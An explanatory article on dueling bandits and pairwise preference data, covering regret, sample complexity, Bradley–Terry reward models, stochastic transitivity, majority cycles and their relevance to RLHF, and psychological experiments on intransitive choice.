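# Learning from pairwise human preferences: what the theory of dueling bandits says about comparison data

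## What does a comparison tell a learner?

Dueling bandits is a problem in machine learning about finding out what people like by asking them to choose between two things at a time. The learner, a program, picks two options from a fixed set, shows them to someone, and finds out only which one that person preferred. Then it picks the next pair. The options may be dishes, rankings of search results, or answers from a language model. The name comes from an older problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler must find the best-paying machine in a row of slot machines by playing them. Writers on bandits therefore call an option an arm, and they call a comparison a duel.

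The two problems differ in their feedback. A slot machine pays out amounts that the gambler can average, while a comparison shows only which option won. Developers of language models collect comparisons when they ask people which of two answers is better, and they train models on the replies. The theory therefore now applies to much more than the search engines it was developed for.

### Why comparisons replaced scores

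Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted a search engine that improves while people use it. Such an engine needs a signal of how well its rankings serve users. Usually, paid judges labelled documents by relevance, and engineers tuned the engine towards a formula computed from the labels. Yue and Joachims objected that the labels are expensive and ignore who the user is and what the user wants, so a better score on the formula may not mean a better search. Clicks come from the users themselves, but people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant, so a raw click count reflects users' habits as well as the quality of the ranking.

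They stopped asking for a quantity because they knew of no reliable method for inferring from someone's behaviour that a ranking is worth, say, 5.6 to them. Earlier experiments had, however, found a reliable way to learn which of two rankings people prefer, which is to interleave their results in a single list and record which ranking's results get more clicks. People tend to click results near the top, but this helps both rankings because both get places there. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) also argues for using comparisons to judge the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, because people struggle to rate these on an absolute scale but can readily name the better of two.

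A single comparison records which option won, but not by how much. The learner can estimate the strength of a preference only by repeating the comparison and counting how often each option wins.

### The preference matrix and the learning loop

When someone compares A with B, A wins with probability q(A,B). The preference matrix is the table of these probabilities for all pairs. One of the two options has to win, so q(A,B) = 1 − q(B,A), a property called reciprocity. An option compared with itself wins half the time, so for K options the learner has K(K−1)/2 separate probabilities to learn. If people may also answer "no preference", researchers can give each option half a point. Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that this gives the same result on average as tossing a coin for the winner.

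Take three summaries of one article, A, B and C, with this preference matrix (each entry is the probability that the summary on the left wins):

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.845 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.155 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An entry of 0.7 can describe different situations. In the search setting, Yue and Joachims interpret the probability as the fraction of users who prefer one ranking to the other, so 0.7 could mean that seven people in ten firmly favour A and three firmly favour B. It could also mean that everyone is unsure and chooses A 70% of the time. If each person answers once, the pooled record of winners looks the same in both cases.

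The gap between A and B is q(A,B) minus one half, so it is zero when the comparison is a coin toss. A has a gap of 0.2 over B and 0.345 over C, and the gaps of B and C over A are the negatives of these. A small gap makes a pair hard to tell apart, and with a gap of zero no finite number of comparisons can settle which option is better. Even with a gap of 0.2, a single comparison of A with B gives the wrong winner 30% of the time, and a majority vote over three comparisons is still wrong 21.6% of the time.

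The theory assumes that the matrix exists, but the learner cannot see it. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues (2018), in *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, describe a loop in which the learner chooses two options, receives a winner drawn at random according to the matrix entry for that pair, and updates its records before choosing again. The simplest record is a tally. If A has beaten B in 14 of 20 comparisons, the learner estimates q(A,B) at 0.7, with a margin of error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Once the whole interval lies above one half, the learner can treat A as better, with a known small risk of error. Bengs and colleagues caution that the tally may be biased, because the learner uses earlier results to decide how often to compare a pair.

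The loop relies on two assumptions: the probabilities stay the same from round to round, and each outcome is independent of the ones before it. Both are idealisations. A person who has just read forty summaries may well judge the next pair differently from how they would have judged it at the start.

### Low regret and low sample complexity

A learner can do well in two senses, and they reward different behaviour.

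Regret measures what people lose while the learner is learning. It is defined relative to a best option, usually one that beats every other option with probability above one half, as A does in the example. The average regret of a round is the mean of the best option's gaps over the two options shown, so showing B against C gives (0.2 + 0.345)/2 ≈ 0.27. The learner's total regret is the sum over all rounds. Strong regret uses the larger of the two gaps instead of the mean, and weak regret uses the smaller.

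| Pair shown | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.17 | 0.345 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.27 | 0.345 | 0.20 |

Whether weak or strong regret fits depends on what people do with the pair. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) use weak regret for a food delivery app, because a customer who finds her favourite restaurant on the list is no worse off for whatever else is on it. They use strong regret for interleaved search results, where each result from the worse ranking takes a place from the better one, so the user is best off when both halves of the list come from the best ranking.

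Papers use the names for regret differently. Yue and colleagues call the sum of the two gaps "strong regret", which is twice the average regret, while Bengs and colleagues note that other papers use "strong regret" for the average itself. This factor of two does not affect how fast regret grows, but it matters when comparing figures from different papers. Chen and Frazier count each round as 0 or 1, depending on whether the best option fills the required places. Yue and Joachims also describe regret as the fraction of users who would have preferred the best option, which is slightly imprecise. For example, 84.5% of people prefer A to C, but the regret counts only the 34.5 percentage points above an even split.

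The theory deliberately allows the comparison in the first row of the table, A against itself. This comparison incurs no regret and gives no information, since its outcome is a coin toss by definition. A learner that makes it has stopped exploring and committed to A. Under average or strong regret, every other comparison incurs regret, so the learner can't gather information without incurring some, but a learner that commits too early may show the wrong option forever. Under weak regret, comparing A with B is informative and incurs no regret, so a learner can keep testing challengers without regret as long as A is in every pair.

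A further difficulty is that the learner, unlike a gambler who sees every payout, never observes the regret it has to keep low. When it compares B with C, it finds out which one won, but the regret for that round depends on q(A,B) and q(A,C), which the comparison doesn't sample. Sui and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix of six options.

In the first version of *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) define sample complexity as the number of comparisons a learner uses before it stops. Every comparison counts as one, whichever options people see, so B against C counts the same as A against B. In each round the learner either chooses another pair or stops and gives its answer, which may be the best option or a full ranking. The answer has to be correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such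 as 0.05. A common relaxation allows an answer that is nearly best, within a stated tolerance.

The choice between the two goals depends on whom a bad option harms. A poor ranking directly harms the search user who gets it. A paid annotator earns the same fee for reading two poor summaries as for two good ones, and the developer's bill depends only on the number of pairs. Sample complexity is therefore the closer measure for comparison data that developers buy. Regret is the relevant measure when a developer asks chatbot users to pick between two answers they actually needed.

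### Scores behind the comparisons

So far every pair has had a probability of its own, and 100 options would mean 4,950 of them. Scoring models cut this down by assuming that each option has a hidden score and that only the score gap, the difference between two scores, determines who wins how often. A link function turns the score gap into a probability. Yue and Joachims ask of it that it rise from 0 to 1, equal one half when the scores are equal, and treat the two options symmetrically. The most common choice is the logistic curve, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

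q(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

where s(A) and s(B) are the scores. Yue and colleagues write it in an equivalent form, μ(A) / (μ(A) + μ(B)), in which each option has a positive strength μ; the strength is e raised to the score. In either form the odds that A beats B are the ratio of the strengths, and the logarithm of the odds is the score gap. A hundred options now need 99 numbers.

The entry of 0.845 in the example comes from this model. A beats B with probability 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, so their score gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85. B and C have the same gap. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so A's odds against C are (7/3)² = 49/9, a probability of 49/58, or 0.845. Another link function would give a slightly different figure. Yue and colleagues also describe a model with normally distributed noise on each option's score. In that model, the same two entries of 0.7 give 0.853.

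The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. C, B and A can have scores of 0, 0.85 and 1.69, or of 10, 10.85 and 11.69. A score by itself therefore has no meaning. When people compare only answers to the same question, the constant can even differ from one question to the next, so the data can't establish that a good answer to one question outscores a mediocre answer to another.

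Fitting the scores means finding the values that make the observed winners most probable. The likelihood of a set of comparisons is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the winners. In practice people minimise its negative logarithm, the sum of −ln σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), where σ is the logistic curve. If A beat B in seven comparisons out of ten, and q is the model's probability that A beats B, the likelihood is q⁷(1 − q)³. This peaks at q = 0.7, which again gives a score gap of 0.85. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, with a force (the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the score gap) equal to one minus the probability the model had given to the winner. At the scores above, a win for A over C pushes their scores apart with a force of 0.155, while an upset win for C pushes them together with a force of 0.845.

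Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this likelihood to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early, well-documented case from OpenAI. The researchers showed people pairs of summaries of a Reddit post, asked which was better, and released a data set of 64,832 comparisons. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered to output one number for a post and its summary. They trained it by minimising the sum above, then fixed the free constant by shifting the scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. They then used reinforcement learning to train a summarising model to produce summaries with high scores, with a penalty for straying far from the model they had started from. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to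 the reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, the one that aligns a model with human preferences and mostly shapes its style.

RLHF differs from dueling bandits in how it picks its pairs. A bandit learner reconsiders which pair to compare after every answer, whereas Stiennon and colleagues sent out large batches and retrained between them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses comparisons already collected, from online RLHF, which gathers new ones during training. The online form is closer to dueling bandits.

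The noise, however, is similar to that in the example. The researchers in the summarising project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. If every pair had the same q and two judges answered independently, they would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and 73% would correspond to a q of about 0.84, close to the value for A against C. Because q varies between real pairs, this is only a rough estimate.

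A reward model also assigns scores to options that nobody has compared, which is much of why it is useful. Suppose annotators compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C, and that q(A,B) and q(B,C) are both 0.7. The fitted scores would put q(A,C) at 0.845. The definition of a preference matrix doesn't require that value, so people could prefer A to C 60% of the time, or 40%.

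## What must hold for comparisons to fit a single ranking?

A Bradley–Terry reward model can fill in the missing entry for A against C because it allows only one value, 0.845. Weaker assumptions allow more than one value. Researchers on dueling bandits have used assumptions ranging from Bradley–Terry to the much weaker one that a single best option exists.

The table lists the conditions roughly from strongest to weakest, mostly using Bengs and colleagues' definitions. "A beats B" means that q(A,B) is above one half, and we assume that no pair is exactly even. The last column gives the values of q(A,C) that each condition allows if q(A,B) and q(B,C) are both 0.7.

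| Condition | What it requires when A beats B and B beats C | Allowed q(A,C) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | The log-odds of A over C equal the sum of the other two log-odds | 0.845 only |
| Some link function | A rising curve turns score gaps into all three probabilities | above 0.7 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity and stochastic triangle inequality | The gap of A over C is at least the larger of the other two gaps and at most their sum | 0.7 to 0.9 |
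| Strong stochastic transitivity | The gap of A over C is at least as large as each of the other two | 0.7 or more |
| Relaxed stochastic transitivity, with γ = 2 | Twice the gap of A over C is at least as large as each of the other two | 0.6 or more |
| Total order | A beats C, so one ranking agrees with every majority | above 0.5 |
| Condorcet winner | Some option beats all the others | above 0.5 |

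### Which condition implies which

The Bradley–Terry model is a link-function model with a logistic curve. Any matrix that fits a link-function model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, both score gaps are positive, and the gap between A and C is their sum, so it is larger than either. Because the curve rises, A is more likely to beat C than A is to beat B or B is to beat C.

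Comparisons can satisfy strong transitivity and the triangle inequality even when no strictly increasing link function fits them. Suppose summaries A, B and C run from best to worst, and 40% of a panel always recognise the better of two summaries while the other 60% toss a coin. The better summary then wins 70% of the time in every pair. Both conditions hold, because A's margin over C equals A's margin over B and B's margin over C. But no strictly increasing link function fits, because the score gap between A and C would have to be twice the gap between A and B and still give the same probability.

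The triangle inequality caps the gap of A over C at the sum of the gaps of A over B and B over C, and a link function doesn't guarantee it. If q(A,B) and q(B,C) are both 0.7 and q(A,C) is 0.95, the gap of 0.45 exceeds 0.2 + 0.2. A link function could still produce these numbers if its curve climbed from 0.5 to 0.7 over the first unit of score difference and from 0.7 to 0.95 over the second. The inequality holds whenever each extra unit of score difference adds less probability than the one before. The logistic curve has this property, so Bradley–Terry implies the triangle inequality as well as strong transitivity. By itself, the inequality is weak enough to permit a cycle, because a negative gap of A over C is always below the sum of two positive ones.

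If q(A,C) is 0.6, A still beats C, but the gap is only 0.1, half the size of the other two. This breaks strong transitivity but satisfies the relaxed form with γ = 2. The same γ, which must be at least 1, applies to every triple in the matrix, and γ = 1 gives strong transitivity. Wu (2024), in *Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how such cases can arise. A sports team may have tactics that work against one opponent, and people choosing between cars may judge one pair by interior design and another by performance. Two options that are far apart in the overall ranking can then be hard to separate when people compare them directly.

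In an extreme example from Wu, A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8, but A beats C with probability only 1/2 + 1/1024. The relaxed condition then holds only if γ is at least about 307. For a finite set of options with a total order and no ties, some γ always satisfies the condition, so it requires more than a total order only if γ is limited.

Strong and relaxed transitivity both imply a total order. If A beats B and B beats C, both conditions make the gap of A over C positive, which rules out cycles of three options. Ruling these out is enough, according to Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same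 argument shortens any longer cycle until three options remain.

Finally, let q(A,C) be 0.4. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A with probability 0.6, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. There is no Condorcet winner either, since each summary loses to one other. If we add a fourth summary, D, that 60% of people prefer to each of the others, D is the Condorcet winner, but A, B and C still form a cycle below it. A learner that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists can therefore look for the best option, but the rest may have no consistent ranking.

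The Mallows model, a standard statistical model of rankings, can produce preferences that fit a single ranking but not Bradley–Terry. Each person draws a ranking at random, and a ranking's probability is multiplied by a factor φ, less than 1, for each pair it orders differently from a fixed central ranking. The central ranking is a total order for the resulting preference matrix. With φ = 0.5, an option beats the one directly below it in the central ranking with probability 0.667 and the one two places below it with probability 0.762. Bradley–Terry would require 0.8 for the second probability, because it multiplies the odds of 2 to 1 at each step to give 4 to 1.

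Bengs and colleagues claim in a footnote to the first version of their survey that the Mallows model violates the stochastic triangle inequality, but the survey's own formula contradicts this. At φ = 0.5, the gap is 0.167 for items one place apart in the ranking and 0.262 for items two places apart, well below the sum of the two one-place gaps. The inequality also holds for other values of φ, because each further place in the ranking adds less to the gap than the place before.

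### The odds test for Bradley–Terry

In the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds that A beats B equal s(A) − s(B). Going round the triangle from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, the score gaps are s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A). They add up to zero whatever the scores are. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so the product of the three odds must be 1:

q(A,B)/q(B,A) × q(B,C)/q(C,B) × q(C,A)/q(A,C) = 1

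Any three options that pass this test also have Bradley–Terry scores. One choice is to let s(C) be zero, s(B) be the log-odds of B over C, and s(A) be the log-odds of A over C. The equation then implies that s(A) − s(B) equals the log-odds of A over B.

With the first two entries at 0.7, the five values of q(A,C) give these products:

| q(A,C) | Product of the odds | What the matrix satisfies |
|---|---|---|
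| 0.95 | 0.29 | A link function, but not the triangle inequality |
| 0.845 | 1 | Every condition |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | Strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, but no link function |
| 0.6 | 3.63 | A total order, and relaxed transitivity with γ = 2 |
| 0.4 | 8.17 | No ranking |

A beats C more often than the scores predict when the product is below 1, and less often when it is above 1.

For a larger set, every triangle has to meet this condition. We only need to check the triangles that contain one chosen option, because its odds against the others fix all the scores. With 100 options, that leaves 4,851 independent equations, which is the 4,950 pairwise probabilities minus the model's 99 free parameters. Bradley–Terry is therefore a very demanding assumption about a large set of options, though it looks mild for any single pair.

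The test requires the true probabilities, but a developer has only counts of people's choices. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds exactly in the three-summary example and people compare each pair 100 times. In 95% of such data sets, the estimated product would fall between about 0.44 and 2.25 because of sampling noise. With that much data, it would be hard to distinguish the panel of experts and coin-tossers, whose true product is 2.33, from a Bradley–Terry population.

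We can learn even less from single answers. If three strangers each compare a different pair from A, B and C, their answers can form a cycle in either direction. Under Bradley–Terry, with the example's numbers, each direction has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or about 7.6%. So about 15% of such triples are cyclic even though the matrix contains no cycle.

### The right order with the wrong probabilities

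Scores can reproduce the majority order, with higher-scoring options beating lower-scoring ones, without reproducing the probabilities through a stated link function. Whether q(A,C) is 0.95, 0.7 or 0.6, the scores 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C reproduce the majority order, but no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures a set of preferences if it scores A higher than B whenever a majority prefers A to B. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a model exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

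A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, rules out a single ranking because no scores can satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A). A finite set of options without cycles can always be ranked. If we start from any option and keep moving to one that beats the current option, we never return to an earlier one, so we must eventually reach an option that nothing beats. We give that option the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

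The negative half of the theorem is strong because the definition is deliberately loose. When preferences form a cycle, no reward model reproduces the majority order, so none with a rising link function reproduces the probabilities. The same looseness makes the positive half weak. It shows that suitable scores exist, but the Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from them may be wrong, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to data may not find such scores.

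Bradley–Terry scores can rank the options correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose q(A,B) and q(B,C) are 0.7, q(A,C) is 0.6, and a developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair. The best-fitting scores correctly put A above B and B above C. But they predict that A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.60, and that A beats C with probability 0.70, so the most lopsided prediction is for the pair that is actually closest to even. This matters in RLHF because reinforcement learning weighs the size of the reward, not just the order of the scores, against the penalty for straying from the starting model.

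In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say that human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model by being cyclic and by differing from person to person.

Pooled answers can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each person obeys it and the pooled preferences contain no cycle. Suppose half the people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9, and therefore A to C with probability 0.988, while the other half choose at random. Everyone passes the odds test. The pooled probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.744, so the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1.87, but the model requires 1. A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's answers needs the pooled answers to obey Bradley–Terry, and can't assume this just because each person obeys it.

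### How consistent people produce a cycle

Pooling can also create a cycle from people who are each consistent. Suppose one person ranks three summaries A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each majority preference has a probability of 2/3, or odds of 2, so the product of the odds around the cycle is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. This is called the Condorcet paradox. It doesn't come from noise or mistakes, so asking the same three people again would not remove it.

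A preference matrix doesn't show whether a cycle comes from disagreement of this kind or from individuals whose preferences are cyclic. According to Raheja and Pochhi, cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons, as with Wu's cars. This can happen within one person. Liu and colleagues assume that every annotator has a strict ranking, so any cycle in their analysis comes from combining annotators' rankings.

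Three options can be ranked in six ways. When Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among these six rankings, about 6% produced a majority cycle. In the rest, the majority preferences fit a single ranking. Larger sets of options contain many more triples, any of which could form a cycle.

### Do cycles become almost certain?

To work out the probability of a cycle in larger sets, Liu and colleagues use what they call the Luce model, in which each option has a positive weight. Each annotator on a panel independently builds a ranking from the top down, drawing the next option from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. Liu and colleagues prove that if the panel has a fixed size of at least three and the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability that the panel's majorities contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of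 options grows.

The proof divides the options into separate groups of three (groups of four for a panel of four). In this model an annotator's ranking of one group is independent of their ranking of another, so the groups form cycles independently. With three annotators and equal weights, a group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, and the probability that no group does is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 options, 84% for 100 and 99% for 300. The true figures are higher, because the proof ignores triples that include options from different groups.

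The cycles arise only when a small panel votes on each pair. In the Luce model, any one annotator prefers A to B with probability λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model, so the probabilities in the wider population pass every odds test and contain no cycle.

Weights of 49, 21 and 9 for A, B and C reproduce the three-summary example. Three annotators drawn from this model produce a majority cycle 1.7% of the time. With 101 annotators, the chance is below 1 in 6,000. As the panel grows, the chance of a cycle approaches zero for any fixed set of options with distinct weights, because by the law of large numbers the majority for each pair eventually favors the option with the larger weight.

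The bound that Liu and colleagues derive weakens accordingly. For m annotators and n options it puts the probability of a cycle at no less than

1 − exp(−(r²/6)^m × (n − 2)/3)

where r is the smallest weight divided by the largest, and m is 3 or at least 5. If the smallest weight is half the largest, three annotators need about 41,000 options before the bound reaches 63%, and five annotators need about 24 million. Because it is only a lower bound, cycles may be much more common than it suggests. But it can't support a claim that they are near certain for panels and option sets of ordinary size.

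Equal weights are an exception, because the bound for them doesn't weaken as the panel grows. About 8.8% of triples form a cycle even when the panel is very large. But every true probability is then one half, so chance alone decides each majority. A reward model that gives all the options the same score represents that population perfectly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained by RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. Whether this follows from the theorem depends on whose preferences count. If the developer wants to satisfy only the three annotators, the cycles in their majority preferences are real, and no reward model can represent them. If the annotators are a sample from a larger public, the theorem's assumptions imply that the cycles are sampling error, and a Bradley–Terry reward model could represent that public exactly. Developers usually hire annotators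 to represent many users, which favours the second reading.

The theorem doesn't cover a panel that grows along with the number of options, and Liu and colleagues leave this case open. As options are added within fixed limits, some weights get very close together, and separating them takes more and more annotators. Liu and colleagues also point out that annotators in practice usually rank only a few answers, whereas the result concerns many.

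The other assumption to test is independence. In the Luce model, an annotator who ranks the shortest answer first in one group of three is no more likely to do so in the next, but real annotators' tastes persist from group to group. Suppose annotators disagree only about length, and each prefers the answer closer to their own ideal length. For any two answers, all annotators whose ideals lie on the same side of the midpoint between the two lengths choose the same answer. If the number of annotators is odd, the majority therefore always agrees with the annotator whose ideal length is the median. That annotator's ranking is the majority ranking, so no cycle can occur, however many answers there are.

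The theorem still holds if some annotators depart from the model. In an odd panel of m annotators, Liu and colleagues allow up to (m − 3)/2 of them, just under half, to have any fixed rankings. The chance that some option beats all the others still goes to zero as the number of options grows, and without such an option an odd panel must have a cycle. But the remaining annotators must still rank independently. The theorem therefore shows that small panels ranking many options in unrelated ways will almost surely produce cycles. How often actual annotators produce cycles has to be measured from data.

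### Assumptions hidden in the matrix

All the conditions so far assume that each pair has one probability, however the question is asked. This means that display order must have no effect. Suppose that appearing first multiplies a summary's odds of winning by 1.3, and that the interface always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. The product of the odds round the triangle is then 1.3³, or about 2.2, even if people's underlying preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Three equally good summaries would appear to form a cycle, each beating the one shown after it. Randomising the order removes this false cycle, but it pulls the pooled probabilities of clear preferences towards one half.

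The learning loop's assumption of stable probabilities can also fail. If tastes shift, or if different people answer different questions, the entries of the matrix describe different populations. For example, each of the three people in the Condorcet paradox might be asked about only one pair. If the first compares A with B, the second B with C and the third C with A, their answers form a cycle even though no pair received conflicting answers. If the first person answers all three questions, the answers form a perfect ranking. Assigning people to pairs at random keeps the entries comparable.

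The loop also assumes that answers are independent. That assumption fails if developers ask someone to rank three summaries and then split the ranking into three comparisons. One person's ranking can't contain a cycle, but three independent answers would form one about 15% of the time under the example's probabilities. The three comparisons carry less information than three separate answers would, so counting them as separate makes the tally's margin of error too small.

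Lastly, the matrix has a single entry for A against B, which is enough only if the preference between them doesn't depend on what other options people can see. In the Luce model, this always holds, because the odds between two options depend only on their own weights. But if a very poor third summary on the same page makes B look better, q(A,B) changes when that summary is removed, and a ranking fitted to comparisons made with it may not hold for comparisons made without it, or vice versa.

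## Do people's comparisons meet these conditions?

In the earlier example, single votes on the three pairs of summaries A, B and C form a cycle about 15% of the time, although the preference matrix contains none. If people tossed a coin for every answer, the figure would be 25%, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. A cycle in someone's answers is therefore weak evidence of an intransitive preference, meaning one that no ranking can represent. To interpret a count of cycles, we need to know how many noise alone would produce.

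### How many cycles noise produces

Collecting more votes on each pair helps, provided that people do prefer one option to the other. The table gives the chance that the majority votes on three pairs form a cycle.

| Votes per pair | Three-summary example | Coin tossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% | 25% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 25% |
| 21 | 0.08% | 25% |

Extra votes make no difference in the last column, because the majority of an odd number of coin tosses is itself a coin toss. Noise can produce more cycles when there are more options. Five options have ten pairs and ten triples, so a person who tosses a coin once for each pair produces 2.5 cyclic triples on average, and produces at least one 88% of the time.

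When cycles are more common than noise alone would produce, they may come from people whose own preferences cycle or from the Condorcet paradox. A single person can also produce the paradox by ranking the options differently on different days.

Researchers can tell these cases apart only by showing the same person the same pairs many times and recording who answered. Developers of language models seldom have such records. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers who analyse RLHF data can usually see the prompt, the candidate answers and the winner, and often the time, but can't rely on having an identifier for the rater. Psychologists have collected better data, though mostly on choices between gambles.

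### Gambles designed to produce cycles

The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment in 1969. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. In 2007 dollars, they ran in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. The chances of winning in neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so a person might ignore that difference and take the larger prize. The chances in the first and last gambles differ by 4/24, so the same person might now take the better chance. That person would then prefer each gamble to the next one, but the last to the first.

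Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to such cycles. He showed each of them all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. They had to choose one gamble every time. He counted a person as preferring the gamble in each pair that they chose more than half the time. He then tested whether these majority preferences fitted a total order, and concluded that individuals can behave intransitively.

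Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute this conclusion on two grounds. The first is that a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which used a more appropriate test, found only one of Tversky's violations to be statistically significant. Few researchers took notice, and Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that reported Tversky's finding as established.

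Their second objection is that the majority of one person's choices can form a cycle even when every choice follows a ranking. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of two places is nearer to where she has been teaching. She teaches in a different building each day, so her rankings on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays are the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox. Over the year her choices form the same cycle, with each preference in it holding two thirds of the time, although she has a consistent ranking every day.

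### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis. They assumed that a person always has some ranking in mind, that the ranking may change from one question to the next, and that the person answers according to the current one. Consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking agrees with at least one of them and at most two, so any mixture of rankings must satisfy

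1 ≤ q(A,B) + q(B,C) + q(C,A) ≤ 2

Someone whose preferences form a fixed cycle would have a sum of 3 or 0. With up to five options, any matrix that satisfies this condition for every triple can come from a mixture of rankings, but larger sets need further conditions. Regenwetter and colleagues call these conditions triangle inequalities, but they differ from the stochastic triangle inequality in the previous section. When A beats B and B beats C, the earlier inequality sets a maximum for the gap of A over C, whereas this one sets a minimum.

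The professor's choice rates add up to exactly 2, so they pass. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a colleague who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majorities follow the order A, B, C, but he chooses C over A 30% of the time, so his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1 and no mixture of rankings could produce his choices. To fit one without changing the other two rates, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

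So neither a total order nor a mixture of rankings implies the other. For three options, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees both. If q(A,B) and q(B,C) are both 0.7, the mixture condition allows any q(A,C) of 0.4 or more. That range includes every value in the previous section's table of odds, including the one that makes a cycle.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data, to pooled answers from earlier studies, and to a new experiment of their own.

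| Data | Sets of choices | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's participants | 8 | 1 |
| Earlier studies, many people pooled | 107 | 4 |
| New experiment: 18 students, three sets of gambles each | 54 | 2 |

The tests used a 5% significance level, so chance alone could produce about five violations in 107 tests and about three in 54. Six of Tversky's participants broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). Both violations in the new experiment came from the same student, each with p below 0.01, so that student may be a real exception.

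The new experiment avoided some of the old one's weaknesses. Regenwetter and colleagues didn't screen the students, and they told the students that one of their choices, picked at random, would be played for real. They used Tversky's gambles in current dollars and added two sets of five. The gambles in one set had equal average winnings, which made them harder to choose between, and those in the other had prizes such as movie rentals. Each student answered every pair 20 times.

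The results also show why counting cycles can mislead. Regenwetter and colleagues arranged each student's answers to a set of gambles into 20 rounds of ten comparisons and counted how many of the resulting 200 triples were cyclic. The counts ranged from 0 to 55. The two sets of answers that failed the mixture test had 29 and 46, but twelve others had more than 29 and did not fail. A student who tossed a coin every time would have about 50, so a high count may mean that the student hardly cared which gamble to choose.

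### Real cycles can pass the test

Some people with cyclic preferences would still pass. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, and otherwise picks one of the six rankings at random. The cycle contributes 3 to the sum and a random ranking contributes 1.5 on average, so the total is 3 × 1/3 + 1.5 × 2/3 = 2, which is still permitted. Someone who held this cycle half the time and its reverse the other half would have a sum of 1.5, the middle of the permitted range.

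Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test detects 76.6% of violations. But they calculated this from randomly chosen probabilities outside the permitted range, and these two people's probabilities are inside it. Michael Birnbaum made a related objection in a 2011 comment in the same journal. He argued that researchers should look at the pattern of a person's answers within each round, because very different patterns can produce the same overall proportions.

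The test also assumes that repeated answers are independent. If someone keeps one ranking in mind for ten minutes and then changes it, their answers cluster and the stated error rates become unreliable. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment has to justify assuming independence, so they spaced out their questions.

In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson added to the evidence for Tversky's conclusions by using Bayesian methods to compare several explanations of his data, and they found his own the best supported. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that the comparison left out mixtures of rankings.

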